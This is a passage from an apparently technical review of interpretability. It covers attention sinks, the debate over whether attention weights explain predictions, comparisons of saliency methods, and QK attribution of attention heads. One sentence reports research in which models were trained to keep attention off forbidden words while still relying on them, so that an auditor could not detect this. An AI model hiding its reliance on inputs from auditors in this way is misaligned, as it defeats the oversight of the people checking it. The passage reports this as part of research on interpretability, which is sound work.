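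They then removed the sinks by shifting the keys of these patches so that they no longer stood out in that direction. They left the queries and values unchanged. In the four models that have sinks and can attend to the whole input in every layer, the most-attended patch was never on the object in question before the edit. Afterward, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model, yet accuracy changed by at most three points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of images where the most-attended patch was on the object rose from 0% to 47%, while 99% of the answers stayed the same.

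The sinks had held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output because their value vectors were small. The attention they lost went back to the text sink and not to the object, which became the brightest patch only because the brighter ones were gone. When the researchers instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy did not improve.

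The edit does not work in every model. It lowered accuracy by three and seven points in two small models with few sinks. Gemma-4 was the main exception. Most of its layers can only attend to nearby tokens, so the question is often too far from the text sink to reach it, and image patches act as sinks instead. Those patches have values of ordinary size, which the model does use. Removing them noticeably changed the model's output and did not clear the map. The same bright patch can be nearly irrelevant in one model and heavily used in another, and the map alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

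The cleaned maps carried useful information. When a model became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues showed it the most-attended region again, enlarged. Across 28 combinations of model and test, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned maps and 2.9 with the raw ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the region chosen from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map.

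*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the same problem in one model trained to control a simulated household robot with three cameras. While debugging, the team mapped the attention from the robot's planned actions to the camera images. The same few cells were bright in every frame, whatever the robot was doing, and the 12 brightest received 32% of the attention to the images. The team traced this to the numbers the image encoder uses to represent each patch's position, which were abnormally large for a few positions.

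The team added registers to the image encoder and a built-in sink to every attention layer of the rest of the model. At first the stray cells remained, since the model had already learned to use them and the new registers barely changed. Partway through training, the team therefore moved the cells' role to the registers by hand, copying the abnormal position numbers into the registers and giving the affected cells the average of their neighbors' numbers. Performance dipped but recovered within a few hundred steps. After that, the maps followed the robot's grippers and the objects, such as a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

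The published before-and-after pictures come from different tasks and use different color scales, so they give only a rough impression of the improvement. Larchenko and colleagues found the new maps helpful for debugging, but they did not test the changes separately and have no evidence that the changes make the robot succeed more often. A map that follows the popcorn bag is more plausible than one that lights up the same cells in every frame, but testing whether the robot's movements depend on the highlighted patches would require changing the patches or the attention to them.

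## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

By 2019, many papers on language models displayed attention weights over a text and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the first formal test of this assumption that they knew of. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and moving attention to different words should change the prediction.

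### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Most of their models were BiLSTMs, a type of network older than the transformer. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector h_t for each word, which can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight α_t, and the model predicts from the weighted average:

prediction = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the score into a probability. These models have only one attention map, and very little computation follows it, so one might expect the map to be easier to interpret than a transformer's maps. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news stories.

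Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance independently of its attention weight in two ways. They computed the gradient of the output with the attention weights held fixed, and they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They compared the resulting rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on just under 70% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% for random rankings. Averages for the other tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Deleting words gave similar results.

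A long text contains many unimportant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ even if attention found the important ones. But gradients and deletions generally agreed better with each other than with attention. And when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The low τ therefore seems to arise mainly because a BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them. Jain and Wallace concede that attention and the other measures may still agree on the few most important words.

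They then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving everything else alone. In one negative review, the model paid most attention to the word "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights α̃ that differ as much as possible from the originals but hardly affect the prediction ŷ:

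maximize JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. TVD measures the change in the predicted probabilities, and ε was 0.01 for classification. For the same review, the search moved the attention to the word "was", and the prediction remained 0.01. For many texts in every task, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum.

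This can happen if the BiLSTM has spread the negative signal to every position. Suppose θ · h_t is −4.6 for each word. Any attention weights that sum to 1 then give a total of −4.6 and a probability of 0.01, so the attention map does not affect the prediction. If instead only the vector for "waste" had a score of −4.6 and all others had 0, moving all the attention to "was" would raise the probability to 0.5. The diabetes task was closer to this second case. When the model had detected diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because the prediction depended on a few indicative words.

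In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith also modified the attention weights of trained models. They found that the weights often fail to identify the vectors that matter most to the prediction, according to Bastings and Filippova's *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020).

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that compute them and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no actual model produced the alternative maps. The model has to reduce an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to a single score, so it isn't surprising that many different weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people use attention as one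 possible explanation among several, so finding another does not make the original false.

They then tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted all words equally. On the two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks because an attention layer that contributes nothing can't be expected to explain anything. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these two tasks.

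Next they trained each model eight more times from different random starting weights to see how much attention maps vary anyway. For patients without diabetes, the maps differed a good deal from run to run, so it is less impressive that the search found very different maps. For short film reviews, the maps were fairly stable.

Their most informative experiment combined two ideas. To answer their own objection to the search, they trained complete alternative models, which had to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The quantity to minimize was

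TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the alternative model, b the original, KL another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and λ the importance of that difference. They then froze the attention weights of both models and gave them to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. If attention picks out informative words, its weights should help this network. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

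| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights guided the simple network better than the weights it learned on its own, so ordinary training directs attention to informative words. The alternative weights were usually much worse guides, and on both sets of reviews they were worse than no guidance.

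But the IMDB result also supports Jain and Wallace. The alternative model's attention had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original, near the maximum, but its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original's. A complete, consistently trained model can therefore classify reviews well while its attention map highlights words that are of little use by themselves. On the diabetes task, however, a similar difference in attention lowered the F1 score to 0.690. Bastings and Filippova describe a more worrying case, in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who receives such a model can't tell from the attention map that it relies on those words.

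Jain and Wallace's alternative maps do not refute the claim that attention can be a useful explanation without being the only possible one, and the experiment with the simple network gives some evidence for it. But a word's brightness on an attention map does not show that the model made its prediction because of that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

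### Methods built to score inputs

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention weights as explanations. In most of the debate, the explanation is for a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Researchers had already designed methods for this, and these usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the answer, while attention weights describe only one step of it. Attention is also not much easier to obtain, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients instead.

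They distinguish between sensitivity, which is how much a change in an input would change the output, and saliency, which is how much the input actually contributed. The two-input wolf classifier has a gradient of 3 for snow on every photograph, including one with no snow. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the husky in deep snow and 0 for the same husky on grass. A related method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs from a blank one to the real one. This helps when the gradient at the real input is close to zero because the model is already confident.

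Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and that its role in a network is worth studying for its own sake. They also note that the debate relied heavily on text classification, where random attention weights do little harm. In machine translation, equal weights make the results much worse, so the findings may not carry over.

One reply is that methods built to score inputs fail too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts that Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), showed that such methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or to the labels. Replacing all the weights of a trained wolf classifier with random numbers, for example, erases everything it learned about wolves and snow, so its heatmap should change completely. If the heatmap still outlines the animal, the outline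 comes from the edges in the photograph and doesn't show what the network had learned. A method that passes this check may still highlight the wrong pixels, so the check can only rule methods out.

Poolpol and colleagues also mention a test by Hooker and colleagues (2019), who removed the highest-scoring parts of the inputs and retrained the models. Several scoring methods did about as well as a random ranking. Bastings and Filippova add that even a better scoring method couldn't fully describe how a network combined the words if it gave only one score per word. For example, the scores couldn't show that "not" reversed the meaning of "good".

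Studies from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare attention with these other methods rank it anywhere from first to last. The studies differ in how they remove an input, in the design of the network and in what the explanation is for, and each of these differences can change the ranking.

### How to remove an input

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of their supposed importance and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The deletion score is the average probability over the whole process, so lower is better.

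Nobody can remove part of an image without putting something else in its place. Bastings and Filippova warn that the predicted probability may fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because an important part is missing.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations of networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They explained a vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of all layers. They used Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last channels by their gradients, for three other networks. When they set the removed pixels to zero, rollout had an average deletion score of 0.211 over three training runs, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the networks explained with Grad-CAM.

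The next table shows how the scores from single training runs changed when the researchers blurred the removed pixels instead, and when they switched to MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects.

| Network and method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
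| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Rollout fell from first place to third because the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Jia and colleagues think that zero is the better choice for wafers, where it stands for the empty background. Blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the network to recognize, which penalizes a map that locates the cluster precisely. This argument is plausible, but it would not settle the choice for ordinary photographs, which have no pixel value that marks a region as empty.

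Even with pixels set to zero, rollout leads partly because the competing results were poor. On ResNet18 and DenseNet121, Grad-CAM did no better than removing pixels in random order, which scored about 0.5.

Poolpol and colleagues found that the removal method had an even stronger effect in breast MRI scans. Their network, based on a vision transformer, classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. When they replaced patches with a value far darker than anything in the scans, the gradient-based methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, while removing patches in random order gave 0.355. Judged by this test alone, none of the methods would appear to work.

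They then used attention masking, which prevents the transformer from attending to the removed patches and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The random order now scored 0.512, while the two best methods, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of rollout, both scored 0.336. The network and the heatmaps were the same in both tests. Attention masking is probably the fairer way to remove a patch, since it puts nothing artificial in the image, but it works only on transformers. The study tested only one network, which classified 57% of 116 test scans correctly.

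### The design of the network

In the wafer study, each network had its own explanation method, so the main comparison can't separate a good method from a network that is easy to explain. Jia and colleagues therefore also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.492, no better than chance, while rollout scored 0.211 on the same network. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so following attention through all the layers helped considerably.

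Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but its attention heads work within small windows, and it has no classification token that collects information from the whole image. Jia and colleagues could not apply rollout to it. Like a convolutional network, Swin-Tiny keeps its information in a grid that gets coarser with depth, which suits Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on how a network passes information to its output, not on whether it is a transformer.

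They also tried RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals. It covers random parts of the image, here 4,000 times, and scores each pixel by how confident the network is when that pixel is visible. On the wafers, RISE beat every other method, with deletion scores between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. It has a natural advantage in this test because it works by covering pixels and the test removes them. But on MVTec AD, RISE beat only rollout and did worse than Grad-CAM on the other three networks, with scores of up to 0.938.

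Rollout's maps scored worst on MVTec AD at identifying the pixels that the network relied on. But they overlapped more with the actual defects than any of the Grad-CAM maps did, so an inspector would probably have preferred them.

### The purpose of the explanation

Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so they can't show a doctor what counted toward "malignant" in particular when a network classifies a scan. In the breast MRI study, attention from the last layer had a deletion score of 0.407 and rollout had 0.413, both clearly worse than the 0.336 of the best gradient-based methods (lower is better). Poolpol and colleagues then averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, which made them no longer specific to one class. Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.475 and that of gradient-weighted rollout to 0.409. Much of the advantage of the gradient-based methods therefore came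 from explaining a specific class. That advantage matters to a doctor asking about one diagnosis, but someone who wants to know where the network gathers its information in general loses little by using attention.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke's *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (2025) combined attention with gradients and with Shapley values, a way of dividing a game's winnings fairly among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining, over all possible orders of joining. Suppose "superb" and "magnificent" each raise a review's score by 0.6 alone and by 0.7 together. Each word adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35, whereas deleting it from the full review would lower the score by only 0.1.

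A popular method, SHAP, estimates such values by running the model many times with different words masked. Eggen and colleagues replaced these runs with a quantity that takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero and averaged over all layers and heads. The value of a group of words was then the sum of the entries that link those words to the classification token.

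They tested the method on BERT models by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. This measure is called comprehensiveness, and higher values are better.

| Method | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
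| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone beat the random order but was well behind the other two. The combined method was about as good as SHAP on short reviews, better on IMDB and worse on news. However, SHAP did better on IMDB on sufficiency, the other usual measure, which tests the model on only the highest-scoring words.

The combined method improves on plain attention because it uses gradients, as the gradient-weighted maps described earlier do. Shapley values contribute little. As Eggen and colleagues point out, when the value of a group is a plain sum, a word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is just its own entry in the sum. Two other versions, in which words interact, did use the game theory and generally performed worse.

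Attention did best in a March 2026 study of machine translation that used explanations of one model to help train another. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied eight methods to a trained teacher model, Marian-MT, to map which source words mattered for each translated word. They then trained a new student model on 220,000 sentence pairs per language, and combined each map with the attention scores in the part of the student that reads the source sentence. A map that captures how the teacher connects the two sentences should help the student translate. The table gives results for translation into English when the student multiplied its attention scores by the map, which was the combination that worked best. Results are in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to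 100.

| Map given to the student | From German | From French | From Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change, so it accounts for both what a head copies and where it attends. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, so merely adding a map did not produce the gains. The ranking was similar when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. In that setup, attention maps raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4 for German.

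Attention maps did less well with a larger teacher, mBART, which directs much of its attention to the last source token, much like an attention sink. For German, the student reached a BLEU score of 39.0 with mBART's attention maps and 51.4 with value zeroing. When the student added the map to its attention scores instead of multiplying the two, the attention maps lowered BLEU slightly, while value zeroing still raised it by 17 points.

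The researchers computed each map from the source sentence together with its finished translation, and they gave the student the map during testing as well. Because the map contained hints about the answer, these gains don't mean that the student became much better at translating. Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the scores only as a way to compare methods.

Even as a comparison of methods, the test may favor attention, because the student is a transformer and uses the maps inside its own attention layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps and measured how often it found the three highest-scoring source words. Across the eight methods, this success rate correlated with the student's BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97. A map that transformers can easily reproduce is useful to a transformer student, but it is not necessarily the most faithful account of how the teacher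 chose its words.

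## Why an attention head looks where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers at Anthropic traced what influenced this answer and found that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" and copied it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this is not a useful explanation, because it leaves open why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Even a perfectly faithful attention map would not show why.

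### Where to read and what to copy

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divide an attention head into two circuits. The query-key circuit (QK circuit) determines how much the head attends to each position. The output-value circuit (OV circuit) determines what a position contributes once the head attends to it. If x_i is the vector at position i, then, leaving out the division by √d,

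A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j)

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and W_OV combines its value and output matrices. An attention map displays the attention pattern A, which is the result of the QK circuit. It doesn't show why the QK circuit produced that pattern, or anything from the OV circuit.

The division between the QK and OV circuits causes a characteristic mistake in small models with a single attention layer. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to the earlier "keep", and its OV circuit responds to "keep" by raising the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head must then also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. The attention map shows "in" attending to "keep", which looks equally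 sensible whether the head is raising "mind" or "bay".

### Induction heads

In models with at least two attention layers, a head can use information that an earlier head has moved. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their small two-layer models, this mainly produced induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the input.

The simplest version would take two heads in the Aunt Sally sentence. The first attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "Sally", it copies information about "Aunt", so the vector there also records that the previous word was "Aunt". At the later "Aunt", the query of the second head, the induction head, matches that record, so the head attends to "Sally" and raises that word's score. Elhage and colleagues tested attention heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing English couldn't help, and the induction heads still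 attended to the right places.

The induction head's map shows which earlier word the model is about to repeat. The first head's map shows only "Sally" attending to "Aunt", with no sign that this matters for a prediction many words later. A gradient-based score may also give the first "Aunt" almost no credit, because when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to that token's key hardly alters the attention weight.

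Large models also have induction heads, but many of them match more loosely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works on rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, because both words contain an "ee" sound. The QK circuit does this complex matching, and the head then simply copies the line break.

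### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out why a head attends to a position, Kamath and colleagues use a method called QK attribution. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the vector at each position as a sum of features. Each feature has a direction and an activation:

x_i ≈ Σ_m a_m · u_m and x_j ≈ Σ_n b_n · v_n

Here the u_m are the features at the position that is attending (the query side), the v_n are those at the position it may attend to (the key side), and a_m and b_n are their activations. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

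score ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m · b_n · (u_mᵀ · W_QK · v_n)

The full version also includes a constant (the bias) and an error term for what the autoencoder missed, so the terms add up exactly to the score. The researchers then rank the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

In this invented example, the second "Aunt" is attending to "Sally", and each side has two features:

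| Query-side feature (activation) | Key-side feature (activation) | Match in W_QK | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (3) | Name of an aunt or uncle (1.5) | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| A name comes next (2) | Any name (2) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A name comes next (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (1.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Aunt" (3) | Any name (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score is 5.9, mostly from matching "Aunt" with the name of an aunt. The real heads also seemed to combine two rules, one favoring any name and the other favoring names of aunts and uncles.

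A ranking like this is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing a feature. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where the QK circuits of the relevant heads used it. In the table, this would lower the score from 5.9 to 2.0. The real model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature directed the attention, because the change did not affect the information that the heads copy from "Sally".

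Real scores have many more terms. For example, 100 active features on each side would give 10,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a head's attention can depend on the balance of many positive and negative pairs, and that nobody yet has a readable description of such a balance.

Some of the score may also remain unexplained. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. They isolated the part of each key that encodes the category by comparing queries and keys that matched in category with ones that didn't. Swapping this part between a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, but not all of it. Their method needs no autoencoder,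 but the researcher has to know in advance which feature to look for.

### Correct answers and mismatched colors

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B, and an attention map would show that it had attended to option B. According to the QK attributions, that option's tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. The relevant heads tended to attend to this feature in any context, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question.

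To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. The heads were therefore selecting an option that the model had already marked as correct. The mark seemed to come partly from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but the error terms hid the rest. QK attribution had explained why the model attended to B, which left the question of how the model had identified B as correct.

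In another case, the model's answer depends on which heads attend to a word. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A map averaged over all heads might look much the same for both questions, since "banana" receives attention either way.

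### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 5.9 and the only other position has a score of 3, the softmax gives "Sally" 95% of the attention. If the other position has a score of 8, "Sally" gets 11%, even though its feature pairs are the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute every position's terms, including the negative ones, but have to look through them by hand to find why a head did not attend elsewhere.

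Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between positions for a head's attention. Their method, ACC++, breaks the head's input into contributions from earlier parts of the model. It removes the most influential ones, recomputing the softmax over all positions each time, until the attention weight being explained falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the explanation for that weight.

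One test of ACC++ used sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly". In GPT-2 Small, one head moves the correct name to the end of the sentence whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair, but it receives different information in each case. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel or repeated structure. The head's attention map would not show this difference, because "to" attends to the correct name in both cases.

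A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions fit their signals significantly better than random text, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model tested. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

### Heads on ordinary text

Researchers usually discover what a head does by studying one task, then name the head after that task. Luger and colleagues built the HeadVis tool to check such names against a large body of ordinary text.

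One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it has two other roles. It attends from the second piece of a long word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends between the two parts of a year, since the model receives 1776 as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three roles, so the head appears to be polysemantic, as some neurons are.

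The feature pairs for the years suggested a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers systematically varied the year in a fixed sentence, however, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention maps and QK attributions had not revealed this limit because they describe single examples.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a broader role. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included a dialogue and a sentiment classification task, and in each the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to use. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test it on every example.

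A third head attends to whatever does not belong. It attends from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in the same country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Someone who assumed that attention connects related words would wrongly conclude that the foreign city was the one most closely related to the country.

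The cause is visible in the weights. Before the head processes them, the vectors for a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.17, on a scale from −1 to 1). The head's query for the country and its keys for those cities point in somewhat opposite directions (−0.47), while its keys for foreign cities are nearly unrelated to the query (0.01). But the 98% figure applies to purpose-written sentences. In ordinary text, many of the head's examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places.

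### Information stored at a position

One of those puzzling examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the same head put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having "a real laugh". QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a".

Luger and colleagues then traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". The later head was therefore contrasting Ivory Coast with Zambia, much as it had picked out foreign cities.

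When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. These figures overstate the effect somewhat because Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Still, attention to "a" was much higher with most foreign countries than with Zambia, as the explanation predicts.

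The attention map shows which position the head attended to but not what information it took from there, as with the patches of sky that stored information about an aircraft. Identifying that information requires examining the features at that position.

### Removing heads

Researchers can also test a head by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. Kadem and Zheng caution that this can put later layers into states that never occur in normal use, so a failure may come from those states rather than from the loss of the head. Replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

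Testing every head separately is slow in a large model. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) uses a faster estimate. It multiplies each head's output by a number ξ, which is normally 1, and computes how quickly the model's error L would change with ξ:

importance of head h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

The heads that attend most strongly are not always the most important. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, compared attention strength with importance in translation models whose encoders (the part that reads the source sentence) had 48 heads. For each head, they averaged the largest attention weight it gave to any word, and they estimated its importance by tracing the prediction back through the network. The two measures mostly agreed. Heads that attended to a neighboring word had an average largest weight above 0.8 and tended to rank as important.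 The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which usually attended to the rarest words in the sentence but had a low average largest weight.

Kadem and Zheng describe the disagreement as much greater. They list the heads that attend to neighboring words among the least important, whereas Voita and colleagues found the opposite. Still, a head can attend strongly and contribute little, for example when it puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink.

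Voita and colleagues then removed heads from the encoder of an English-to-Russian model while continuing to train the encoder. Translation quality fell by only 0.15 BLEU after they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads. Those 38 heads may still have been contributing before their removal, because the remaining heads could adapt during training.

Other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled component even without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increased its effect. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.4 because later components make up the other 0.6. Someone who looked only at the drop would underestimate what the head does in the intact model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured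 this gap for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had partial backup, but removing them still changed the logits noticeably.

Kamath and colleagues probably encountered the same effect in the Aunt Sally example. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, so that none could start attending to "Sally" instead, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

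A single head may also be the wrong thing to remove, because heads and functions don't always match one to one. Removing the line-width head would also disrupt its handling of years and long words. Several heads can also share a function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple components that can extend across heads. One head in the second layer was the obvious "previous token" head, but removing a single component of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads of that layer that had attended strongly to them. The heads seemed to share a rule for where to read, while their OV circuits mostly read different information from those positions.

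A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a function that emerges only from several heads together and is hard to see in any one of them. The previous-token result does not quite qualify, because one of the heads clearly shows the behavior by itself.

Intervening on attention heads can be useful even when nobody knows why they attend where they do. In a 2025 experiment described by Kadem and Zheng, Basile and colleagues identified and suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language. Toxic output fell by 34 to 51%, depending on the test, while suppressing randomly chosen heads was much less effective. The 32 heads evidently contributed to toxic output, but much of it remained without them.

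## How decision boundaries are measured and drawn

Feature visualizations and attention maps describe parts of a network. Decision boundary analysis treats the network as a whole and asks how its answer changes with the input. For two possible answers i and j with logits f_i and f_j, let

F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x)

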